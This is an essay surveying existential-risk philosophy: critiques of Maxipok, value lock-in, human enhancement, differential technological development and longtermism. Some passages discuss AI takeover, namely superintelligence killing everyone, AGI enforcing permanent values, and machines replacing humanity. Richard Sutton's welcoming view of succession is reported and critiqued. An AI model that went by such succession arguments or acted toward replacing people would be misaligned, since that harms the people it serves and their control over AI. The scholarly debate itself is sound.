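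Maxipok is attractive because judging whether an action makes a catastrophe less likely, though hard, is easier than estimating how good each possible civilisation would be over the next billion years. Its drawback is that all OK outcomes count equally. A future that achieves everything humanity could hope for and one that achieves two thirds of it might both qualify as OK, and Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the better one.

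### Improving the futures in which we survive

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that maximising humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that Bostrom had shown reducing existential risk to be the best way to do it. In a companion post, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, he broke the standard argument into premises. On this argument, humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation, so the expected value of the future is too, and maximising humanity's long-term potential therefore matters most. Some actions can also reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount, and the conclusion is that we should judge actions chiefly by their effect on that risk. This does not follow if some other action, such as improving the values a future civilisation starts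 out with, could raise humanity's potential by a comparable amount.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turned this gap into a general case against Maxipok. They compare each action with a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money, and they split the difference in expected value into two parts:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- ΔEV is the expected value of action *x* minus the expected value of the baseline *b*.
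- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes action *x*, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if one takes action *x* and no existential catastrophe occurs, and Kb is the same quantity under the baseline.

They call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. They call Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving futures better or worse. Because the formula gives a catastrophe a value of zero, it leaves out a third kind of benefit, making a catastrophe less terrible if it happens, for instance by making a permanent tyranny less cruel.

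To show that the two parts can conflict, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists can build biological weapons capable of killing everyone on Earth. Countries could unite under a strong world government, which would lower the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

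If the value of the future under the baseline is set at 1, then Pb = 0.99, Px = 1, Kb = 1 and Kx = 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net impact is −0.04, so the world government does more harm than good. Someone who followed Maxipok strictly would establish it anyway, because it makes an OK outcome more likely. The two options would be equally good if the risk of extinction without the government were 5% instead of 1%.

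The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the 5% loss never ends. If authoritarian control eventually faded and the future returned to full value, the loss would shrink in proportion. It would equal the gain of 0.01 if the control lasted for a fifth of humanity's remaining history, which is 200 million years if humanity has a billion years left. A world government that lasted a million years would reduce the future's value by only 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the gain from preventing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi therefore have to argue that institutions created this century could last for geological ages.

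### Are surviving futures nearly all alike?

One way to defend Maxipok is to deny that we can make much difference to how well the future goes if humanity survives. This requires an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. In simplified form, it says that almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. If so, we can improve the future substantially only by making a near-best future more likely and a near-worthless one less likely, which is what Maxipok prescribes. Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk was more useful the more sharply the likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones.

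A defender of Dichotomy could hold that civilisations converge on good values. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi interpret this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. They reply that an immortal dictator with a perfectly stable regime might learn what is morally best and not care. Or, if he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he might make sure he never heard them. The future would then depend on what he happened to want, which could be almost anything.

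An economic argument also supports convergence. Most people care at least slightly about doing good, and each extra unit they spend on themselves benefits them less as they grow richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction from her own consumption equals the natural logarithm of what she spends on it, and every unit she spends on doing good adds a thousandth of a unit of satisfaction. Once she is consuming 1,000 units, consuming another would add only a thousandth, so she spends everything beyond that on doing good. If she has a million units, 99.9% goes to doing good. Future people may be so rich that even a weak moral preference would lead them to spend nearly all their resources this way.

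MacAskill and Assadi object that the preferences that never run out need not be the good ones. Someone might want to collect star systems as a hobby. Many people might each want to be the richest, and compete without end. Even sincerely moral people could be mistaken and spend a galaxy's resources on temples to their favoured god. A reader of the paper replied that people who want to do whatever is right, without being committed to a particular cause, would share evidence and come to similar conclusions. This would make the surviving futures more alike. But sharing evidence wouldn't help with people committed to particular causes, as the reader granted, since no amount of evidence will settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

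Another defence is that good futures are easy to reach because value has an upper limit. In the version that MacAskill and Assadi examine, the value of an outcome is *f*(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ), where each *v* is one individual's well-being and *f* always rises with the total but levels off below the limit. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on a flourishing Earth or beyond it. Few of us would give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If it is near the limit, most futures in which humanity does well may be near it too.

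This works only if the ceiling is at a convenient height. If it is too high, surviving civilisations could still differ greatly in value. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, survival can add little value. The value of saving humanity would also depend on how many happy aliens there are and how well ancient societies fared. This resembles Parfit's objection, based on the ancient Egyptians, to averaging well-being over all lives.

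Suffering poses a worse problem. MacAskill and Assadi think it implausible that badness has a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could in principle reach around 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as things can get, but a hell filling all those systems is some 10²² times as bad as a hell filling one, then even a probability of about one in 10²² of the larger hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A person who held this view would have reason to favour extinction, so the view does not support Maxipok.

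One reader replied that beings whose lives are worse than death could end their lives, so large populations of them are unlikely unless somebody deliberately creates suffering as a threat. This makes a vast hell less probable, but it is hard to see how it could bring the probability below one in 10²², especially since anyone who built a hell on purpose would presumably prevent its inhabitants from killing themselves.

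Finally, the best use of resources might be so much better than the others that every future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. In their precise version of this claim, the other good uses that people are likely to choose produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the very best ones.

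MacAskill and Assadi consider the evidence inconclusive. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as their best moments and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Anyone who prefers the guarantee is in effect denying that the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as the best they have known. This preference is weak evidence, as MacAskill and Assadi partly concede, because people may be unable to imagine what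 they are turning down and humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible.

### Dividing the universe

Even if valorium exists, the future could achieve some of its possible value rather than all or almost none. Different groups might divide space between them, with some producing valorium and others pursuing something nearly worthless. The value of the future would then be roughly proportional to the valorium producers' share of resources. If they controlled 30%, the future would achieve about 30% of its possible value.

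Under the formula, such a small shift could matter as much as a larger change in the chance of survival. Suppose the best possible future has a value of 1, and humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe but an expected value of only 0.3 if it does. Raising the 0.3 to 0.31 has a trajectory impact of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by three percentage points has an existential impact of 0.03 × 0.3, which is also 0.009. The lower the expected value of the surviving futures, the stronger the case for improving them rather than making survival more likely.

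This is the strongest part of the case against Dichotomy, but one critic argued that it could support the opposite conclusion. If thousands of independent groups divide space, their successes and failures will tend to average out, so the total will be hard for anyone to change. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This criticism is sound if present actions can influence only a few of the groups, but not if we can still influence the values that most of them will start from, as MacAskill and Assadi believe.

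They also argue from uncertainty. Nobody knows whether values will converge, whether goodness has a ceiling or whether valorium exists. Averaging a distribution in which futures fall into two clusters with one in which they are spread out gives a spread-out distribution. We could give the two-cluster theories extra weight if they put more at stake, as the valorium theory may do, but there would be no natural place to stop. By the same reasoning, a theory on which the best use is a hundred thousand times better than the rest deserves more weight than one on which it is a thousand times better, unless we think it at least a hundred times less likely. A theory with a factor of ten billion would outweigh both.

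### How lasting is lock-in?

A person who rejects Dichotomy could still defend Maxipok by claiming that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually fade. Empires and ideologies don't last, so a world government founded this century may make no difference in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would justify a narrower rule. If only extinction has permanent effects, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Work on making AI systems share human values would no longer be a top priority, because machines that killed every human could carry on a civilisation of their own.

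They also think the claim is probably false. They define lock-in as civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider this at least as likely this century as extinction. In value lock-in, a particular set of values becomes permanent in this way. They describe two mechanisms.

The first development is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least human ability in every area, that somebody instructs to enforce a constitution. Human guardians die and their successors change their minds, but a machine could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload an old version to check that its goals had not drifted. The second is the settlement of space. If the distances between stars make a settled system much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that claim territory first could hold it and impose their values on it indefinitely.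 The outcome could depend on events long before either development. For example, a dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and obtain AGI before those twenty years end.

Both mechanisms are conjectures about technology that nobody has built, and neither comes with a model of how often such regimes would fail. One reader pointed out that an AGI would keep learning about the world, and that new evidence might change what its original concepts meant to it, so that it came to interpret fixed instructions quite differently. Some randomness in its decisions could also let a society escape eventually. These doubts matter because, in the world-government case, the regime has to survive for 200 million years before its harm equals the benefit of preventing extinction. Even a one-in-a-million chance of collapse per year would almost certainly end it long before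 then. Lock-in therefore has to be extraordinarily secure to matter as much as extinction, unless its effects are far worse than a 5% loss.

But if its effects are far worse, it may already count as an existential catastrophe. This was the most effective reply in the online discussion of the paper. The critic suggested that most lock-ins that would predictably take us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise attainable. An altruist following Maxipok would then already be trying to prevent them. The critic conceded some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

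The disagreement is therefore largely about the typical size of a lock-in. A permanent loss of 5% falls well short of both thresholds Greaves suggested for an existential catastrophe, 50% and 90% of expected value, so Maxipok gives no reason to avoid it. Neither side has good evidence about whether most lock-ins would resemble the 5% case or the 90% case. Both cases are a problem for those who think survival comes first because survivors can correct their mistakes later, since lock-in would prevent those corrections.

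### A rule of thumb with exceptions

The same critic complained that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom made. In their precise version of Maxipok, any action that is near-best overall in the highest-stakes decisions must also be near-best, or close to it, at reducing existential risk. They suggest thresholds of 90% of the maximum possible impact for the first and 88% for the second. One good counterexample would refute this claim. But Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which can have counterexamples and still be worth using if people do better with it than with any other rule they are likely to follow.

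MacAskill and Assadi propose instead that we avoid harmful lock-ins and improve those that occur. They want altruists to work on "grand challenges", meaning events around which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and the institutions in place when AGI arrives. They would sometimes delay an irreversible decision, for instance by temporarily banning claims to other planets or making major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

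This rule requires much more knowledge than Maxipok does. An altruist has to know which values or institutions would be better over millions of years, which thoughtful people disagree about, and a mistake could become permanent. Rival powers would also find it harder to cooperate on this rule. One commenter noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Delaying irreversible decisions avoids some of this difficulty, since people with opposed ideals can all want more time to argue for them.

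The paper does not argue for less work on preventing catastrophe. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, says in a summary, *Against Maxipok*, that the argument leaves the absolute value of this work unchanged. That is true for a reader whose estimate of the average value of a surviving future stays the same. A reader who used to expect survivors to achieve 90% of what was possible, and now expects 30% because of the examples of the dictators and temple-builders, should value preventing extinction a third as much as before, though a third of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives is still an enormous number.

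## Human enhancement as safeguard, danger and replacement (from 2008)

Changing human beings could affect the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the value of the future. Kinder people might be less likely to start a nuclear war, while cleverer people might find a vaccine sooner or design a more dangerous virus. Transhumanists had treated security, technological progress and wide access as conditions for enhancement. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued the reverse, that humanity may need enhancement to survive.

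### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu made the argument in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). For most of history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Human moral psychology is adapted to those conditions, so altruism and the sense of justice work best within the group. But modern technology can affect the whole planet far into the future. Persson and Savulescu conclude that we urgently need moral enhancement, an improvement in people's motivation to do what is right. They think education alone probably can't supply enough of it, so they want to add drugs, genetic selection or other biological methods.

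One premise is that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. The bioethicist Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called this "manifestly absurd", pointing to a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a plane carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that such rescues require someone else to have endangered lives first. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few get the chance to save as many people.

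They also argue that even if saving were as easy as killing, it would do less good than killing does harm. A killer deprives the victim of all the good in the rest of her life, whereas a rescuer secures only one of the countless conditions she needs to go on living. This argument is unconvincing given their own definition of benefiting someone, which is making her better off than she would otherwise have been. If she would have died today but instead lives another forty years, the rescue gave her all of those years.

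The premise about opportunities is enough for their purposes. They call an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever "Ultimate Harm". One attacker could cause it with a single success, so defenders have to stop every attempt.

Persson and Savulescu fear that cognitive enhancement, which improves memory, reasoning or attention, would speed up science and so give more people access to weapons that could kill everyone. Suppose that a million people could each release a virus this deadly, and that each has a one in 100 million chance per year of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that somebody releases one within a century is about 63%. With ten million such people, the catastrophe would be almost certain. If moral enhancement then made each of them 90% less likely to act, the risk would only fall back to about 63%, so moral improvement has to keep pace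 with the spread of dangerous abilities.

Moral enhancement also has to reach the right people. Persson and Savulescu, quoted by the Prindle Institute (2022), suggest making safe moral enhancements obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most need them are least likely to volunteer. *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* rejects compulsion, arguing that illiberal ways of ensuring survival themselves cause some existential harm. But if would-be attackers refuse treatment, a voluntary programme may leave the risk from them almost unchanged.

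The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) objects that the designers of a compulsory programme would share the moral defects they were trying to cure. This doesn't show that the task is impossible, since people with flawed morals sometimes build institutions that restrain them, such as courts. But it does mean that the first version would probably contain mistakes, which a compulsory treatment would spread to everyone.

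No such treatment exists, and Persson and Savulescu admit that one may arrive too late. Their evidence that one is possible includes studies of identical twins, whose sense of justice tends to be similar, and a claim that women are on average more empathetic than men. This evidence suggests that biology influences moral motivation, but it falls far short of showing that a drug could safely improve it. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, experiments suggest that brain stimulation would change some moral decisions but not others.

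*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that more moral motivation could even make some people more dangerous. Someone who believes that human extinction would spare animals enormous suffering might become more willing to act on that belief if a drug made her more compassionate. The problem is her belief, which a treatment for selfishness would not correct.

### Harris and the freedom to fall

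Harris accepts that people often fail to do what they know they should. He objects, drawing on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, that virtue requires being "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, doing right would no longer be a choice.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma about free will. If freedom is compatible with our choices being fully determined, a treatment that determines us to do good more often does not reduce that freedom. If freedom requires that our choices not be fully determined, no treatment can fully determine them, and we can still choose to do wrong. A morally enhanced person would find cruelty unthinkable, as a kind person already does, and few people consider the kind person unfree.

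This is a good answer about the treatment's effects, but it doesn't justify forcing people to take it. A person who had no say can complain about that even if she acts freely afterwards. Harris goes further and says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. But extinction would also end everyone's freedom, so anyone who values freedom has to compare a restriction on it with the chance of losing it altogether.

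His other objections are more practical. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. A careless technician could release a virus as easily as a malicious one, and making people kinder won't deflect an asteroid. Harris thinks cognitive enhancement is our best defence against such dangers, and that people would die every day it was postponed.

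Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever proposed to postpone cognitive enhancement. In 2008 they said that scientific progress was for the worse "in one respect", because it made weapons of mass destruction easier to misuse. They later speculated that since about the middle of the twentieth century it had been for the worse all things considered, and would remain so until people could handle its products responsibly. They still wanted research to continue, because finding a means of moral enhancement depends on it. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese similarly object that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement.

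So the two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both want more science, and Persson and Savulescu would be content if cognitive methods alone improved people's morals. They differ from Harris over whether some of the research should go into changing motivation directly. Harris complains that moral enhancement would only reduce malevolence, never eliminate it, but a reduction could be very worthwhile. In the example with a million potential attackers, making each of them 90% less likely to act would lower the century's risk from 63% to about 10%.

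### Smarter researchers before smarter machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want cognitive enhancement for a narrower purpose, which is to help solve the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone unless researchers solve this problem first, so their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for a worldwide halt to its development. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they propose genetically enhancing people to work on alignment.

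Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who believed they were close to turning lead into gold and couldn't tell that they weren't. Most sciences can survive such overconfidence because experiments eventually expose it. With superintelligence, the first serious failure might kill everyone who could have learned from it. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and know when a solution really works.

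The proposal requires governments to stop the race to superintelligence first, because the enhanced researchers might need decades. The candidates should already be visibly altruistic, their enhancement should be modest and gradual, and they should work in an institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that worrying about a power grab is reasonable, but they think people with ordinary human emotions and brain structure are a much safer starting point than an AI whose motives nobody understands.

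*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same website, suggests that the researchers could help even if they never solved the problem. They might design better treaties and institutions. They might also speed up medicine so much that society had less reason to rush towards superintelligence for its benefits.

Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, expects enhanced people to be harder to align than AI. Developers can copy an AI, pause it, restore an earlier version and inspect at least some of its reasoning, but they can't do any of this with a person, and clever people can deceive their supervisors. If we came to depend on a much more intelligent group, we would have to trust its members not to neglect or harm us.

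Beren describes a larger programme than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. It would use eggs and sperm grown from other cells, repeated selection or editing of embryos, and artificial wombs to produce millions of people whose IQs might exceed 300. At $100,000 each, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million of them. A team of modestly enhanced volunteers would be easier to supervise and would not take over the economy. But its members would still have ordinary human ambitions, and past kindness is uncertain evidence of how someone will behave after gaining extraordinary influence.

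Beren's estimate of the timing is a more direct challenge. The technology might take 15 to 30 years to develop, and the first children enhanced with it would need another twenty to grow up, so he expects a wait of at least 40 to 50 years. Some advocates hope for brain implants or other methods that would work in adults. Unless such methods work, governments would have to enforce the halt for about half a century, against people who may want superintelligence to extend their own lives.

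Without an effective halt to AI development, smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) addresses this worry because several people had raised it. An enhanced researcher could use the same skills at a safety institute or at a company racing its rivals, so the case for enhancement as a safeguard depends on what her society rewards.

### Which technology comes first

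These proposals rest on differential technological development, a principle Bostrom set out in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a useful and profitable technology, but thought governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies arrive, and should speed up protective ones and slow down dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, they could fund vaccines and sensors while holding back research that makes pathogens deadlier.

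In a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom used the same reasoning to suggest that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because a friendly superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology. Suppose each technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction when it arrives, and a superintelligence that humanity survives would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, so the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

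Yudkowsky and Soares in effect want another technology, human enhancement, to come before superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence would now carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that enhanced researchers could lower it to 10% after 45 years. If other existential risks amount to 0.1% a year, the total risk from waiting is about 14%. If they amount to 1% a year, the total is about 43%, and waiting loses most of its benefit. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be almost certain to cause extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would still prefer to wait.

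It's harder to apply the principle to enhancements that help with every kind of research. Imagine a dangerous virus will become possible in 20 years and a vaccine in 30. If cognitive enhancement doubles the speed of all research, the virus arrives in 10 years and the vaccine in 15, so the unprotected period shrinks from 10 years to 5. But suppose protection comes instead from an inspection treaty, which diplomats will finish in 25 years however fast scientists work. Then the same doubling lengthens the unprotected period from 5 years to 15.

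Economists have examined related trade-offs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites work by Charles Jones suggesting that societies may do best to redirect innovation towards safety as they grow richer. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument that faster growth could improve long-run survival even if it raised near-term risk, because a rich society would spend more on protection. This reasoning supports Harris's optimism about general progress, provided that money can buy protection in time.

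### Competition after enhancement

Enhancement could also end in disaster without weapons or malice. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what would happen if people could copy and modify their own minds while competing freely for resources. He thought this competition might gradually eliminate everything we care about, even as civilisation became more complex and productive.

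In one of his scenarios, uploaded people, whose minds run on computers, outsource parts of their thinking to specialised software. They replace their inborn arithmetic module with a faster standard one, and later do the same for planning and negotiation. Each replacement makes them more competitive. Eventually the whole system may consist of modules that exchange information efficiently but have no conscious experience. It would go on trading, inventing and spreading through space, but none of this would be good or bad for anyone.

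In another scenario, the agents might remain conscious but have no time for anything except work. Music, humour and friendship take time and energy. Bostrom thought that some of these activities may have benefited our ancestors by advertising qualities that were hard to fake, such as health or intelligence. Future agents would not need to advertise their abilities this way if they could prove them by opening their minds to inspection.

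A small disadvantage would be enough if it lasted. Suppose two groups start out equal in number, and one grows by 10% a year while the other spends a little of its income on pleasure and grows by 9%. After 1,000 years, the pleasure-seekers make up about one in 9,000 of the total. Their numbers have still grown, but they would shrink if the larger group could take the resources they needed.

If technology makes settled territory easy to defend, a community that enjoys itself could keep what it has while others expand elsewhere. If technology favours attackers, the community may have to give up its pleasures or disappear. Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making authority, which could tax or restrict the most ruthless competitors. A singleton might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so the remedy brings back the danger of a permanent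 bad regime.

The argument also creates a difficulty for *Transhumanist Values*, in which Bostrom defended people's freedom to choose their own enhancements, with limits when their choices substantially affect others. In the outsourcing scenario, each person has a good reason to accept a replacement, and no single replacement harms anyone much. The harm comes when millions of such choices change the conditions under which everyone else has to compete.

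### When changing the species is the loss

Some opponents regard enhancement as a threat even if it produces flourishing posthumans. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They predicted that posthumans would see unmodified people as inferior and might enslave or kill them, unless unmodified people struck first. Because of this risk of genocide, they called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

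That prediction requires two distinct populations, one much more powerful than the other. It doesn't require the human species to have any special value, since genocide would be terrible in any case. Gradual enhancement open to everyone would make two such populations less likely to emerge, which gives transhumanists a further reason to support wide access. Annas and his colleagues also thought that nobody was entitled to alter the species for everyone else without a decision by a body representing the whole world. This claim is about who has the authority to act, so it applies even to safe and popular technology.

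Francis Fukuyama thought the loss would be to human nature itself. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that equal rights rest on an essential quality that all humans share, which he called Factor X. He identified it with the way reason, language, emotion and consciousness combine in a whole human being, rather than with any one of them. On this view, changing one part might damage the whole, and people with different natures might no longer recognise each other as equals.

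People already differ greatly in intelligence and temperament without having different rights, so a moderate change in either would not necessarily destroy equality. Fukuyama would have to say how large a change removes Factor X, and his account makes this hard to determine. His concern is stronger for extreme changes, such as removing the capacity for grief or breeding people who enjoy servitude, but many transhumanists would oppose those too.

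Another reason for caution is biological and doesn't depend on the idea of a human essence. A paper in a bioethics conference's *Book of Abstracts* argues that widespread editing for the same desirable traits could reduce the variation that helps populations resist disease. Enhancement could then make a pandemic more dangerous, even if every edited child were healthier in normal times.

On Fukuyama's view, a rich and happy civilisation with no recognisable humans might already have suffered an existential catastrophe, whereas a transhumanist would see a permanent ban on enhancement as the catastrophe. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction could accept either outcome, so long as it left humanity or its descendants safe.

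### Successors

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could include both the biological descendants of humans and machines that humans built. Replacement of humans by machines would count as an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed most of the potential for a desirable future. If the machines led excellent lives and achieved everything we could have hoped for, it might not count as one.

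The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed this prospect in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to become our "artificial offspring", work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes. Humans, like ageing parents, would "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because our successors could remember almost everything about us.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, has defended succession more recently. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he gave four reasons to expect it: humanity has no single government or agreed view that could direct what happens, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He concluded that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably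 succeed us. He sees this as a great transition in the history of the universe, from self-replicating life to designed intelligence, and thinks we should be proud of it.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that succession will happen, so Sutton needs a separate argument that we should take pride in it. Part of his argument is that we can choose to regard intelligent machines as our offspring, but parents usually care whether their offspring are happy and decent. People could also make his first premise false. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they think governments could act together. They also doubt that developers understand the minds they are now creating, whereas Sutton expects us to understand the intelligence we design.

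In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Daniel Faggella describes his podcast as asking how we should "define and create a worthy successor". On this approach, replacement is morally acceptable only if the successor is good enough, so people can disagree with current AI developers and still welcome some future machine as a successor. Deciding what makes a successor worthy is difficult. If consciousness is necessary, a brilliant machine without it would not qualify, and we don't yet have a reliable test for consciousness.

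Bostrom's case of someone who painlessly kills six billion people and replaces them with similar ones counts against letting even worthy successors replace humanity. The new population is just as large and, if we assume it is just as happy, the outcome is no worse on the total view. If the new people were 1% happier, the total would rise by the equivalent of 60 million lives, and the replacement would be an improvement on that view. Bostrom still rejected it because six billion people would die involuntarily.

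His reason is about protecting people alive now, whatever replaces them. It isn't a reason to favour humans over machines as such, and in the same essay he called speciesism unacceptable and said that the well-being of artificial minds matters. It also doesn't apply to every form of replacement. If people gradually chose to stop having children, lived out their lives in comfort and left the world to machines, nobody would have died involuntarily to make room for the machines. Moravec's fading parents could be like this, although nothing in his picture guarantees them a choice.

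How an outcome is judged therefore depends on what must survive. The table assumes that all the conscious machines in it lead excellent lives and share humane values.

| Outcome | The human species | People alive now | What makes life valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines painlessly kill everyone and take over | Lost | Lost | Preserved |
| People choose to have no more children, and conscious machines succeed them | Lost | Preserved for their natural lives | Preserved |
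| After several generations, unconscious software displaces everyone | Lost | Preserved for their natural lives | Lost |
| A permanent treaty bans enhancement, and humans flourish as they are | Preserved | Preserved for their natural lives | Preserved, though transhumanists would say much is missing |

Someone who wants only values to survive has no reason to object to the first outcome, which most people would consider monstrous. The third outcome is acceptable to someone who cares only about people alive now, because the unconscious software arrives after those people have died. Protecting only the species rules out all three kinds of succession, including one that everybody freely chose. A policy that avoids the worst of these outcomes has to protect both present people and whatever makes life valuable, and those who agree with Fukuyama will want it to protect the species too.

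### Access and reversibility

Wide access reduces some dangers of enhancement and increases others. A small group that became much more intelligent could dominate everyone else, but making everyone that intelligent would increase the number of people able to design a virus. A moral treatment, by contrast, protects the public best when the most dangerous people take it. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* reports Allen Buchanan's argument that enhanced people's work could also help those who remain unenhanced, for example by lowering prices or limiting pandemics and climate change. Those benefits wouldn't protect the unenhanced from people who wanted to rule them.

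Caution is easier when people can undo a mistake. A patient can stop taking a drug that makes her reckless, but she can't undo what she did while taking it. An inheritable genetic change passes to her children, who never agreed to it. Nobody can restore an adult brain to an earlier state. A society could refuse to repeat a failed experiment, but the people it had created would still be there, with the same rights as anyone else.

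The incremental exploration that Bostrom recommended only works if society can stop after each step to see what happened. In the competition he described a year later, anyone who stopped would fall behind those who went ahead. The steps would also be slow because, as Beren points out, an experiment that alters embryos takes about twenty years to show what kind of adults they become. Five such steps, each waiting for the results of the last, would take a century, and humanity would have to survive every other existential risk in the meantime.

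## Longtermism and its claim to rest on more than utilitarianism (from 2013)

Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Like Bostrom, they are interested in how many people could live after us, but many of them want an argument that non-utilitarians can also accept. Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that what matters most "from a global perspective" is to do what is best, in expectation, for the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years.

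Beckstead's reasoning starts, like Bostrom's, from the astronomical expected value of a long future, but it covers anything we could do to change the future's course, whether or not it reduces existential risk. He discusses only good and bad consequences for the world, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still think that keeping a promise to a friend comes first.

Beckstead needs assumptions about value to infer that a long future would be a valuable one, and he tries to use weaker assumptions than the total view. Roughly, he assumes that history as a whole goes better if its separate periods go better, that a period goes better if more good things happen in it, that its timing doesn't affect its value, and that a chance of something good is worth the value of that good times its probability. Someone who cares more about knowledge or art than about happiness could accept all of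 this. But in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the project, Beckstead wrote that if we relax his conditions significantly, the far future matters much less and causes such as health in poor countries become more pressing.

### Two theses and two drafts

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (September 2019), Greaves and MacAskill went further than claiming that the far future is one key priority. They defended both axiological strong longtermism, which is about which options are best, and deontic strong longtermism, which is about what people ought to do. Someone who thinks morality often permits doing less than the best could accept the axiological thesis and reject the deontic one.

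The 2019 paper applied both theses to "a wide class of decision situations". In each situation, the best option, or the one we ought to choose, belongs to a fairly small group of options with the best effects on the very long-run future, which begins 100 or even 1,000 years from now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) limited the theses to the most important decisions people face today. They claimed that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits then than in the near future. The deontic thesis is that we ought to choose an option with both features.

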